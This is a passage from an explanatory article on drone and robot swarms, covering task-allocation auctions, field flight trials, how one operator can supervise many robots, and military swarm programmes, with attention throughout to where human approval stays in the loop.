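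| Site | A's bid, no zone | B's bid, no zone | A's bid, with zone | B's bid, with zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre 2 | **90** | 45 | **90** | 25 |
| Kilometre 6 | **70** | 65 | 50 | **65** |
| Kilometre 9 | 55 | **80** | 35 | **80** |

Without the zone, boat A wins the sites at kilometres 2 and 6, boat B wins the site at kilometre 9, and the total score is 240. With the zone, boat A would have to travel 10 kilometres to reach the middle site, so its bid falls from 70 to 50 and boat B wins that site with 65. The total drops to 235. The officer has changed which boat does the work without giving either boat an order to do it. (How an officer draws such a zone on a screen is a question of interface design.)

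However, both boats have to receive the zone. If boat A misses the update, it will still bid 70, win the middle site and head straight through the seal colony. Choi, Brunet and How showed that their algorithm avoids conflicting assignments even when robots have inconsistent information. This keeps both boats from being assigned the same site, but it doesn't stop a boat with an old map from entering a forbidden area. As a precaution, boats could withhold their bids until they confirm that they have the current map.

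### What the auction guarantees

Choi, Brunet and How proved that, under certain assumptions about scoring, the auction settles on a conflict-free assignment whose total score is at least half of the best possible total.

The auction can lose almost half of the best possible score. For example, suppose two boats each have one sample bottle left. Boat A would score 10 at the pier or 9 at the reef, while boat B would score 9 at the pier and can't reach the reef. Boat A outbids boat B for the pier, so neither boat samples the reef and the total is 10. Sending boat A to the reef and boat B to the pier would have scored 18. The auction misses this because each boat bids for its own best task without considering what the other boat can do instead.

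The one-half guarantee depends mainly on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A task must never become more valuable to a robot because the robot has already taken on other tasks. An extra task must also never lower the total score. The robots need consistent information for scoring and enough working links to finish the auction. *Distributed Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) later proves a bound of 1/(1 + κ) for a different method, where κ measures how much one choice can change the value of the next. Under diminishing returns κ is at most 1, so this bound is also never below one-half.

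Ordinary missions can violate the main assumption. Suppose the officer wants to know whether a factory outfall is polluting the water, which requires one sample from each side of the outfall. Either sample is worthless alone, so a boat gains nothing by bidding for the first one, and the auction may leave both uncollected even though the pair would be valuable.

In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), engineers have satellites bid for observation tasks. The program that scores the satellites' schedules doesn't always produce diminishing returns, so the engineers adjust, or "warp", the bids so that the satellites can still reach agreement. They also found that the auction's stopping condition would leave too little computing time for scheduling.

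Missing information also weakens the guarantee. If a boat hasn't received a message that another boat is sampling nearby, it will overestimate the value of its own sample. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) measures this overestimation by how far the sum of the robots' bids exceeds the value they achieve together. In the paper's method, overestimates lower the quality of the assignment, but the assignment still follows the rules on who may take which task.

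Designers also have to choose how many tasks a robot may put in its bundle. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) compares limits of one and twelve tasks in missions with ten targets. With perfect communication and an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, the higher limit cut the robots' total effort by 19%, from 80.93 to 65.56 steps. But the last robot finished 45.6% later, after 34.09 steps instead of 23.41, because the robots did fewer tasks in parallel. Two other allocation methods showed the same trade-off. Long bundles would suit an officer who wants to save fuel, unless the mission has to meet a deadline.

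Whichever limit the designers choose, the guarantee applies only to the score, and people decide what the score measures. An auction that achieves the best possible total score can still send boats to the wrong places if the officer assigned high values to the wrong sites.

### Outdoor flights

Vásárhelyi and colleagues note that flocking models that are stable in simulation often start to oscillate once they are subject to delays, sensor errors and limits on acceleration. Their model has 11 adjustable parameters, too many to tune by hand, so they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best settings and varies them. Each tuning run tried 15,000 combinations of settings, scored each in a ten-minute simulation of 100 drones, and took two to six days on a supercomputer.

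The team then flew 30 quadcopters outdoors, all at the same height, in square areas with sides of 200 to 260 metres. The drones flew at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second for 10 to 15 minutes, with no leader and no central computer. They turned together at the virtual walls, split to pass virtual obstacles, and did not collide. Their average distance from their nearest neighbour ranged from 12 to 30 metres, and the closest pairs were between about 5 and 15 metres apart. These distances did not leave much margin for error, because satellite positioning was off by 2 to 3 metres and communication could drop out for about a second, during which a drone at top flocking speed travels 8 metres.

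The settings that scored best in the evolutionary algorithm's simulations produced dense flocks that coordinated better but occasionally collided. The researchers therefore strengthened the drones' repulsion by hand before flying them.

In 2022 a team led by Xin Zhou of Zhejiang University in China flew ten small drones through a bamboo forest, where, according to ScienceAlert, they swerved between branches and bushes and over uneven ground. DroneXL (2022) reports that each drone had stereo cameras and an onboard computer to process data and communicate with the others. The team's paper, *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild*, describes a planner that adjusts the shape and timing of a drone's path together, so a drone can avoid another by going round it or by slowing down to let it pass.

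In 2023, Balázs and colleagues flew 100 drones that each followed their own series of targets instead of moving as a flock. The targets were random points on the edge of a circle with a radius of 125 metres, so the drones' paths kept crossing. The drones used two layers of airspace 14 metres apart and travelled at 6 metres per second. Each drone broadcast its destination as well as its position and velocity, which helped the others predict its movements.

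None of the drones collided, but a few times they came closer than the 3 metres that the researchers had used to define a collision risk in simulation, though never closer than 1.5 metres. The researchers advise anyone repeating the flight to keep the drones further apart. The simulation was otherwise accurate. With the same settings, it predicted that the drones would progress towards their targets at 3.52 metres per second, and they actually progressed at 3.57. The team also simulated 5,000 drones at a constant density. A 50-fold increase in drones hardly changed average progress but increased the number of close encounters about 270-fold.

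All three of these swarms relied on communication between drones. Choi, Ko and colleagues, however, flew five drones indoors and outdoors that exchanged no messages and used no satellite positioning. Each drone scanned its surroundings with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and recognised the other drones by reflective tape on their bodies. The leader followed preset waypoints, while the followers didn't know the destination or which drone was the leader.

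The followers also learned to coordinate instead of using an engineer's formula. The team trained them in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The team rewarded the followers for staying with the flock, avoiding obstacles, flying steadily and keeping neighbours in view. When the team removed the reward for flocking, the followers hovered at the start while the leader flew away.

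In simulated trials with five drones in a realistic forest, the learned method brought the whole group to its destination without a collision 72% of the time. Three rule-based methods, which the team tuned for the comparison, succeeded between 5% and 31% of the time. The learned method was less reliable with larger groups. With 5-metre gaps between obstacles, its success rate fell from 97% with four followers to 46% with ten. The drones had to stay at similar heights to keep one another in the LiDAR's field of view, so the group of eleven spread out to about 4.6 metres wide and could barely fit through the gaps. The real flights were single trials, so they show that the method can work on actual drones but not how often it succeeds.

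The drones in this swarm don't exchange messages, so a radio failure can't disrupt their coordination, but they depend on a leader. If the followers lose sight of it, they have no destination. A commander could redirect the whole group by contacting only the leader, which is useful when radio coverage is poor. But if the leader were lost, the followers would have no destination and the commander would have no way to give them a new one.

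Other recent flights tested safety methods. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports on 140 outdoor vehicle flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones each. The drones used reachability analysis, which works out where each vehicle could go in the next few moments and checks for possible collisions. The researchers found that success outdoors depended heavily on how well the method's assumptions matched the hardware, and they kept modifying the method as the flights went on.

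Several teams also keep their safety rules separate from their coordination rules. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes flights near Bordeaux in which the flocking software could change the strength of alignment and attraction in mid-air. A separate commercial system handled take-off and landing and kept the drones inside the permitted area. The simulated swarm with fading claims likewise leaves collision avoidance to a separate mechanism. This gives a commander some limits that don't depend on predicting the flock's behaviour.

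Small drones may not have enough computing power to coordinate as well as they do in simulation. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) reports flying four quadcopters outdoors, each using LiDAR to find its own position. Each drone chose its movements by simulating many possible futures, but its onboard computer could test fewer of them in each control cycle than the workstation used for the simulations.

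Some swarms designed to be decentralised still rely on a central computer when they fly. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) describes a method in which each drone needs to exchange information only with its two closest neighbours. Researchers tested it on 26 February 2026 with five small commercial drones, which flew over a football field in Toulouse at no more than 2.5 metres per second. Because of hardware limits, each drone sent its data through its controller and a mobile device to one ground computer, which calculated the commands for all five and sent them back the same way. The researchers did not measure the delay this caused. If the ground computer had failed, all five drones would have lost their coordination at once.

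## How one person commands many robots

A swarm that divides up its own work still needs a person to set the task. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research on how people direct swarms and gives three reasons for keeping an operator. A person can correct the software's failings, may know things that the robots can't sense, and can pass on a change of plan. For example, if a ferry captain phones the coastguard to report a smell of oil, the drones won't act on the report unless the officer redirects the search.

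### Four ways to influence a swarm

In the simplest method, the operator picks a behaviour from a library, such as "spread out", "flock" or "gather", and the robots run it by themselves until the operator picks another. This takes little bandwidth, but the operator has to foresee what each behaviour will do in a particular place. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people tried to make a simulated swarm cover as much ground as possible among obstacles, and could only tell it to spread out or gather. With practice, their share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80% over 50 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

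An operator can also change the settings of a behaviour. In one flocking model, the settings are the distances at which rules much like Reynolds's take effect, and changing them can make the group mill about, circle in a ring or travel in parallel. This is difficult because the settings affect the pattern only indirectly. Kolling and colleagues found that engineers mostly adjust them at the design stage. They also describe a proposal to give drones a "conformity" setting that determines whether a drone follows the operator's suggestion about where to look, but nobody had tested the idea with users.

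In leader-based control, the operator steers one or a few robots and the rest respond to them. In a small study, people who steered single robots to push or direct their neighbours found radiation sources significantly better than a fully autonomous swarm did. Operators had more control when the other robots could recognise the leader and copy its heading than when the leader could only shift its neighbours' average heading, but the group coped better with large sensing errors in the second case. Continuous steering also needs a fast radio link, which a swarm won't have when a headland blocks the signal.

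The last method is to change the environment, usually a virtual one. An operator might place a beacon on a digital map that makes any robot nearby run a certain behaviour, or lay a virtual scent trail that slowly fades. The robots' rules stay the same, and only robots near the beacon or trail are affected. The exclusion zone around the seal colony worked this way. Researchers have used virtual scents to control up to 50,000 robots in simulation. However, in a foraging task with the same seven behaviours available, untrained operators did better by choosing behaviours directly than by placing beacons.

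### Playbooks and stated goals

A playbook combines these methods into prepared plans. A play might be "surround this building and watch the exits", with blanks for the building, the start time and the number of robots. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, compares the operator to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it. A playbook saves a lot of work during the mission, but someone has to write the plays beforehand, and the operator can choose only from those plays.

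Alternatively, the operator can state a goal and leave the plan to the robots. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the operator moves through a virtual-reality view of the area and marks important regions on a tablet. Each robot keeps choosing movements that bring the swarm's division of time between places closer to the one the operator asked for. If a coastguard officer gives the harbour 60% of the importance and the open coast 40%, a drone swarm that has so far split its time equally will shift towards the harbour without the officer choosing which drones move.

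The researchers tried their control method at a field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. They expected it to reduce the operator's mental effort but had not yet tested whether it did.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can direct effectively at once. The usual estimate depends on interaction time, which is how long a robot needs the operator's attention, and neglect time, which is how long it can then work acceptably without that attention.

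After attending to one robot, the operator has that robot's whole neglect time free for others. Each of the others takes up one interaction time, so the operator can attend to neglect time ÷ interaction time of them before the first robot needs help again. Adding the first robot gives

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 90/10 + 1 = 10.

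This schedule works only if the operator never pauses, switches between drones instantly, and each drone needs help exactly when its turn comes. In practice, the operator has to find the next drone on the screen and remember what it was doing. If that takes five seconds, each turn lasts 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to 90/15 + 1 = 7.

Drones also have to wait because they need help at irregular times. Suppose each of ten drones works for an average of 90 seconds before needing an average of 10 seconds of attention, with both times varying randomly (following exponential distributions, a common assumption in queueing theory). A drone then waits an average of about 20 seconds for the operator, and the ten drones get about as much done as eight on a perfect schedule. If switching between drones adds five seconds to each turn, the average wait rises to about 52 seconds.

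Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the drones have problems independently. Drones flying in the same area are likely to be hit by the same gust or lose satellite positioning together. If all ten signal an alarm at once, the last one waits 90 seconds even if the operator switches between drones instantly. To handle such moments safely, the operator needs fewer drones than the formula allows, or drones that can respond to emergencies without help.

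### When one order covers the whole group

Fan-out assumes that each robot needs its own share of the operator's attention, which a swarm is meant to avoid. Kolling and colleagues describe the difference with notation from computer science. The operator's work is O(n) if it grows in proportion to the number of robots, n, and O(1) if it stays the same however many there are.

When robots work independently, the operator's effort is O(n), so twice as many robots take twice as much attention. Drawing a search area on a map takes O(1) effort if the robots can divide the area and avoid collisions by themselves. Effort can also grow faster than the number of robots. If several robots are pushing the same box but can't coordinate, correcting one may mean correcting all the others.

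An operator who commands the group may not need to see every robot either. In another foraging experiment in the survey, people who saw only the swarm's centre and average direction performed about as well as people who saw every robot's position.

Fan-out becomes relevant again when the operator splits the swarm. An operator with a hundred drones in five groups has five things to attend to. If each group can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage all five with time to spare. If the groups get in one another's way, the operator's effort grows faster than the number of groups. Kolling and colleagues think most operators will face this problem, because complex missions usually require separate groups.

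Good coordination among robots doesn't make it easier for a person to approve their individual actions. Kolling and colleagues give confirming weapon releases as an example of O(n) work, which grows in proportion to the number of robots, because the operator has to confirm each release in turn. A coastguard officer can send twenty or two hundred drones to search a bay with one stroke on a map, but if each spray needs approval, the officer still needs two minutes for every suspicious patch. Two hundred drones would find the patches sooner than twenty, but the officer would have a longer queue. Even if one person can control a thousand drones, we therefore know very little about how many of the drones' actions that person can judge.

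### Why a second order can make things worse

A swarm sometimes does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, although the fan-out formula treats inattention as harmful. This benefit, called neglect benevolence, occurs because the robots need time to settle after an order, and a new order can interrupt them while they are still adjusting to one another.

Suppose three drones fly side by side, 10 metres apart, at 10 metres per second, and each can detect neighbours up to 35 metres away. An officer orders them to fly east, but compass errors send the left drone 30 degrees too far left and the right drone 30 degrees too far right. Every two seconds, each drone averages its heading with those of the neighbours it can detect. By the first averaging, the outer drones are 40 metres apart and can detect only the middle one, so their errors halve to 15 degrees, then to 7.5, and so on. After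 ten seconds, each outer drone is about 30 metres from the middle one and flying almost parallel to it.

Now suppose the officer sees the ragged start and repeats the order every two seconds. Each repetition makes the drones rely on their faulty compasses again and cancels the averaging. After about six seconds, the outer drones can no longer detect the middle one, and the group has split into three even though every order was correct.

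*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the effect and proves that it exists for a class of linear systems, whose equations of motion are fairly simple. It also gives an algorithm for calculating the best time for the next order.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) reported the first experimental evidence in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. They asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square and find coloured targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together, so the operator had reason to keep the group intact. The robots misread each heading order slightly and then averaged their headings, much like the three drones above.

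Each participant did the task three times. One mission had no communication delay. Another had a 10-second delay in each direction, so the participant saw the result of an order 20 seconds after giving it. A third had the same delay, but the screen also showed each robot's predicted position.

| Condition | Average number of orders | Connectivity | Average targets found (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
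| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the links between neighbours hold the group together. When there was a delay, people waited to see what their last order had done, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues reasonably take this as support for neglect benevolence.

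However, the experiment is weaker evidence that waiting improves the mission. People gave the most orders and found the most targets when there was no delay, and the experiment did not vary the number of orders separately from the delay. Walker and colleagues concluded that frequent orders gave people more control over the swarm's direction but reduced its cohesion, and that different strategies could succeed. The later survey by Kolling and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the experiment, reports that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, which is a stronger claim than the numbers of targets support.

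People can learn how long to wait before giving an order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, studied people who had to time an order for a swarm to change shape. With practice, participants came close to the best moment, and displays of the robots' progress towards agreement could improve their timing. A coastguard screen could similarly show that the drones are still settling, so that an officer doesn't mistake a slow response for a lost order.

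### One supervisor and a hundred robots

The best-known field trials of one person supervising a very large group of robots were part of DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. Teams took mixed swarms of ground robots and small drones to US Army urban training sites and used larger swarms over successive exercises.

The team behind Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics (CCAST) designed the system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The final exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme featured more than 100 vehicles, according to Oregon State University. The team used cheap vehicles so that it could afford large numbers, then had to work out how to launch them from a small area without congestion. Both launch space and the operator's attention therefore limit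 the size of a swarm.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied CCAST's swarm commander during the programme's final field exercise. The commander used a swarm of different kinds of robot (hence "heterogeneous") to carry out militarily relevant missions, while the team recorded objective measures and the commander's own ratings.

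Commanders rated their workload, stress and tiredness every ten minutes. According to Oregon State University, researchers also used physiological sensors in the final exercise. An algorithm estimated five components of workload and combined them into an overall figure, which the researchers could compare with a threshold for overload.

The estimate often crossed that threshold, although each overload lasted only a few minutes, according to the university's account. The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 mixed robots on real-world missions, and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports the same conclusion.

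Whether one person can supervise a large swarm depends on what supervising includes. The commander selected and adjusted plays, and left the detailed movements to software. Adams says it would be impossible for one person to drive so many vehicles. This is good evidence that a trained person can keep a large swarm on its mission. It doesn't show that the same person could examine a hundred separate proposals to use force, or that such supervision would be legally or morally sufficient.

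The periods of overload are also hard to interpret. A swarm that coordinates itself can carry on while its commander catches up, which may be why the missions succeeded. But a commander who is overloaded for three minutes may not notice a robot that needs stopping, and researchers can't tell from a completed mission whether that happened. They could find out by introducing faults at busy moments and measuring how quickly the commander responds.

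A swarm with a single supervisor also needs other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. The commander set objectives and turned them into a plan but did not command the swarm directly. The field staff launched, recovered and repaired the vehicles. A coastguard that replaced twenty pilots with one supervisor would still need people to change the batteries and refill the dispersant tanks.

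### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon wants software that would let people command groups of robots in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026, it launched a competition to develop this software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with up to $100 million in awards. The organisers are the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

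The Orchestrator is supposed to turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out. Frank Donovan, the Marine general who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state their desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities without clicking through menus or programming behaviours. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

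The aim is for an ordinary member of the armed forces to direct a group of unmanned vehicles without special training (Breaking Defense, 2026). The vehicles could come from different manufacturers and work in different environments. According to NextGen Defense, the system must also combine data from across the fleet in real time and stay within constraints that the operator sets. The launch announcement doesn't specify which actions, if any, would need separate approval after the operator gives the order.

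The competition is a series of "sprints", each harder than the last, and a company that fails one is eliminated. The Defense Innovation Unit promised that companies would work alongside operators and prove their software in an operational environment, and that those that succeeded would receive follow-on contracts.

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's new organisation for autonomous warfare. He said that work with industry was producing tools that respond faster and reduce the operator's workload. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced workload and could integrate different unmanned systems.

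The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many vehicles one person directed, how often the software misinterpreted an order or how much training the operators had. Strasiser's statement can't replace those figures, because it comes from an organisation with an interest in the programme's success.

### How an order can change in translation

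*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, points out that human goals are largely qualitative while machine goals have to be quantitative. Someone has to translate human goals into machine goals, usually by writing a function that scores each possible outcome. With a voice interface, software does part of this translation during the mission, after the engineers have finished their work.

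Suppose a coastguard officer tells twenty drones, "Keep the oil near the lighthouse away from the oyster beds before dusk, and hurry." A colleague who knows the coast would understand the order, but software has to fill in several details.

| The officer's words | What the software has to settle | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "near the lighthouse" | A boundary on the map | It uses a radius of 2 kilometres when the officer meant 500 metres, which covers 16 times the area |
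| "keep the oil away" | Which actions are allowed | It sprays dispersant when the officer wanted the drones to track the oil and guide a boat to it |
| "before dusk" | An exact time | It uses the time of sunset, too late for the boat crew to work safely |
| "and hurry" | What the drones may sacrifice for speed | It skips the second drone's check on each patch |

These mistakes can happen even when every drone works properly. The swarm could divide the work perfectly, keep every drone at a safe distance and finish on time while carrying out the wrong order. Kolling and colleagues describe robots that watch a person's orange glove and use a consensus algorithm to settle what a gesture means. Consensus helps when a few robots have a poor view, but if the gesture itself is ambiguous, the robots can all agree on the wrong meaning.

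Small error rates also add up. If software translates 98% of orders correctly and an officer gives 50 orders in a day, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. A mistake in a group order can affect all twenty drones, whereas a pilot's mistake usually affects one.

One safeguard is to keep the software that interprets an order separate from the software that checks it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the American company MSBAI in which a language model translates a person's intent but makes no consequential decisions. A separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits and can block it, and a validated model or algorithm makes the final decision on whether the action is physically sound. The company has used the system to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft,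 but it acknowledges its strongest evidence comes from engineering simulations and space operations.

In the coastguard example, a rules engine could block any spraying within a kilometre of the oyster beds, regardless of how the language model interpreted the order. But it can only enforce limits that someone has written down. If the officer asks for 15 litres of dispersant and the software transcribes this as 50, the rules engine will allow the order because it is still within the mission's 200-litre limit.

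To catch that kind of mistake, the software could show the officer how it has interpreted the order before acting on it. It would draw the boundary on a map, list the permitted actions, and give the amount of dispersant and the finishing time in numbers. Repeating the officer's own words would not be enough, because "near the lighthouse" sounds right whichever radius the software has chosen. The software would also need to mark the details it had filled in itself, since those are the most likely to surprise the officer.

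Reading orders back takes time, though, which adds to the workload the Orchestrator is meant to reduce. Suppose each group of drones can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs a new order that takes 10 seconds to give. One officer can then supervise 90/10 + 1 = 10 groups. If checking the translation adds 15 seconds to each order, the fan-out falls to 90/25 + 1 = 4.6, so the officer can supervise only four.

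## What military swarms in use and on trial decide for themselves

The drone groups reportedly used in combat are much smaller than the hundred-robot swarm in DARPA's OFFSET exercises. In the best-described group, a person picks the target and the drones work out how to reach it. Manufacturers and journalists still call such groups autonomous, by which they may mean any of three abilities.

In group navigation, drones plan their routes, keep apart and divide an area among themselves. In terminal guidance, a drone steers itself over the last stretch towards an object that a person has chosen. In unaided target choice, the machine decides which object to attack, within any limits people have set.

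### Perdix and Gaza

The Pentagon demonstrated group navigation on a large scale in October 2016. According to the US Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones called Perdix over China Lake, California. The drones made decisions collectively, changed formation and adapted when members joined or left.

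William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, said the swarm had no leader because every Perdix communicated with every other. That gets harder as a swarm grows, because three drones make 3 pairs and 103 drones make 5,253 (103 × 102 / 2). Roper also said that humans would always be in the loop in the Pentagon's future battle network. He was describing plans, since the announcement doesn't describe the drones attacking anything or looking for a target.

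Israel may have been the first country to use a drone swarm in war, in Gaza in 2021. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article reprinted from The Economist, says that the Israel Defense Forces used a swarm to track down Hamas groups firing rockets. It says that how the drones communicated is unclear, and it doesn't give their number or say who chose the targets. The account suggests that several drones searched together, but not that any attacked without a person's approval.

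### Ukraine's small groups

Ukraine has a strong incentive to let one person control several drones. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a preset path, according to The Straits Times. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, said a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms. He intended the first to be in service by the end of that year.

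Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with a group of one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers then engaged it automatically. The automation therefore did not extend to finding the target.

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a similar division of work in Ukrainian command centres. Software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator assesses the information the drones have collected, confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. Fink and Westlake say they develop such systems, so they know how the software works but also have a commercial reason to emphasise human control.

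Fink and Westlake also report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That is about 110 missions a day, which would make the software one of the most heavily used products of its kind. But the count begins 17 months before the three-drone group's reported first success, and Fink and Westlake don't say how many missions involved more than one drone. The software may, for example, have helped a single drone navigate when satellite positioning failed. The figure is therefore better evidence that autonomy software is widely used than that swarms are.

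Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones. If every drone had to exchange data directly with every other, there would be 300 pairs, compared with three in the three-drone group. Larger groups usually rely on mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's messages, but these are also hard to scale up. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Straits Times that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, largely for this reason.

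The British defence research institute RUSI is more optimistic in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*. It argues that better software for managing signals has already made it possible to launch several drones from uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, a tactic people once dismissed as too difficult. This is easier to achieve than a mature swarm, since drones can avoid interfering with one another's signals without making any decisions together.

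Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, handles communications, navigation and route planning for first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The drones navigate on their own to an area the operator has set, circle there and stay in radio contact. They attack only when a person instructs them to, and only targets that the operator has identified.

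An operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which individual drones might have been too slow to stop. His account is first-hand, but it doesn't include the number of drones or any comparison with other methods.

It also points to a weakness in relying on a person to identify each target. Having drones already circling overhead shortens the flight to the target, but not the time the operator needs to identify it. In a fast assault, an operator with ten drones waiting has less time to examine each target than one whose drones are still on their way.

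### The V2U's order of targets

Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly use their wing colours to divide up targets. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target.

The underlying idea dates back at least to Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago. When a crew fires several Brimstones together, the first attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. The V2U also checks what the drone ahead has done, so the group gets a second attempt at an important target.

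This check depends on each V2U keeping the drone ahead of it in view. If it loses sight of that drone, it may go before its turn, and the drones behind it may follow.

Suppose five coastguard drones use the same rule to mark five patches of oil, starting with the largest. Drone 3 loses sight of drone 2 in fog and moves up to patch 2. Drones 4 and 5 follow, moving up to patches 3 and 4. Drones 2 and 3 now both mark patch 2, and no drone marks patch 5, even though none has broken down.

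Drone 3 can't detect whether drone 2 has crashed or is only hidden. In a radio-based swarm, a drone waiting for another's claim to fade has the same problem. Drones that coordinate by sight don't need a radio link, but fog, smoke or a sharp turn can disrupt them much as a lost message would.

How serious the fault is depends on who ranks the targets. If people list particular targets before launch, the drones only divide up the work. A drone that attacks out of turn still hits something on the list, though the group wastes a drone and misses a target. If the V2U's own software ranks whatever its camera finds, the drones are choosing targets unaided, and a disturbance in the order of attack could change what they attack. The Straits Times describes the order without saying who sets it, and cites no source, so it is not established that V2U groups choose targets unaided, although they may.

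### Trials in 2026

Britain has a swarm of eight aircraft for the Army to experiment with. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested two designs with industry, one by the Saab company BlueBear and the other by a group led by Applied Intuition. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, told Parliament the first phase finished in April 2026, according to Forces News (2026). The Army has since completed eight weeks of experiments and plans more trials through 2027.

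Dstl describes the demonstrations as "collective control" and mentions reconnaissance as one task the Army wants swarms to do. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon defines true swarms as robots that people command as a collaborative group. Neither statement specifies whether the eight aircraft recognise objects by themselves, propose targets or simply fly where software sends them. Eight weeks of use by soldiers is more than most demonstrations get, but it doesn't show outsiders which decisions the Army intends to delegate.

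In a trial by the AUKUS partners, Australia, Britain and the United States, operators received areas to search and launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain in southern England. The drones divided up the ground, scanned it and sent back images, according to Lance Corporal Kai Smith, a drone operator who took part. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) begins its account with swarms "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands", a phrase that can cover much more than the job Smith describes.

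The drones were therefore picking out possible targets for a person to look at, and neither the Australian account nor the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) mentions an attack. The people looking at the images still depended on what the software had learned to recognise. Soldiers improved the software by repeatedly confirming its identifications, and a drone pilot from the Irish Guards called supplying images "a mammoth task".

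The British Army says that before a swarm acts, it needs clear rules on what it may do, and compares this to giving a soldier orders. The three countries had to agree on such rules. They also linked their servers, so that anything a British swarm found went straight to the Americans and Australians. On a future mission, the person judging a suspicious vehicle may therefore be looking at another army's images, selected by that army's software.

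Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised the attack, after which the drones flew to three separate targets and struck them. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* adds that software handled the navigation, formation and guidance. Both articles rely on the company's announcement. If it is accurate, the drones guided themselves to their targets after the operator had authorised all three strikes.

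Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that the company's drones attack targets in order of priority and that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. This means that the operator's approval applies to the target and doesn't have to be given again for the replacement drone. But the approval gets older with each replacement. If a bus stopped beside the target while the second drone was on its way, the operator would have approved the attack before the bus was there.

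### Lockheed Martin's wall of drones

Lockheed Martin's defensive swarm, Coordinated Autonomous Remote Intercept (CARI), leaves fewer decisions to people. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it demonstrated CARI at a US Army event for testing prototypes. The drones form a three-dimensional "wall" in front of an approaching hostile swarm.

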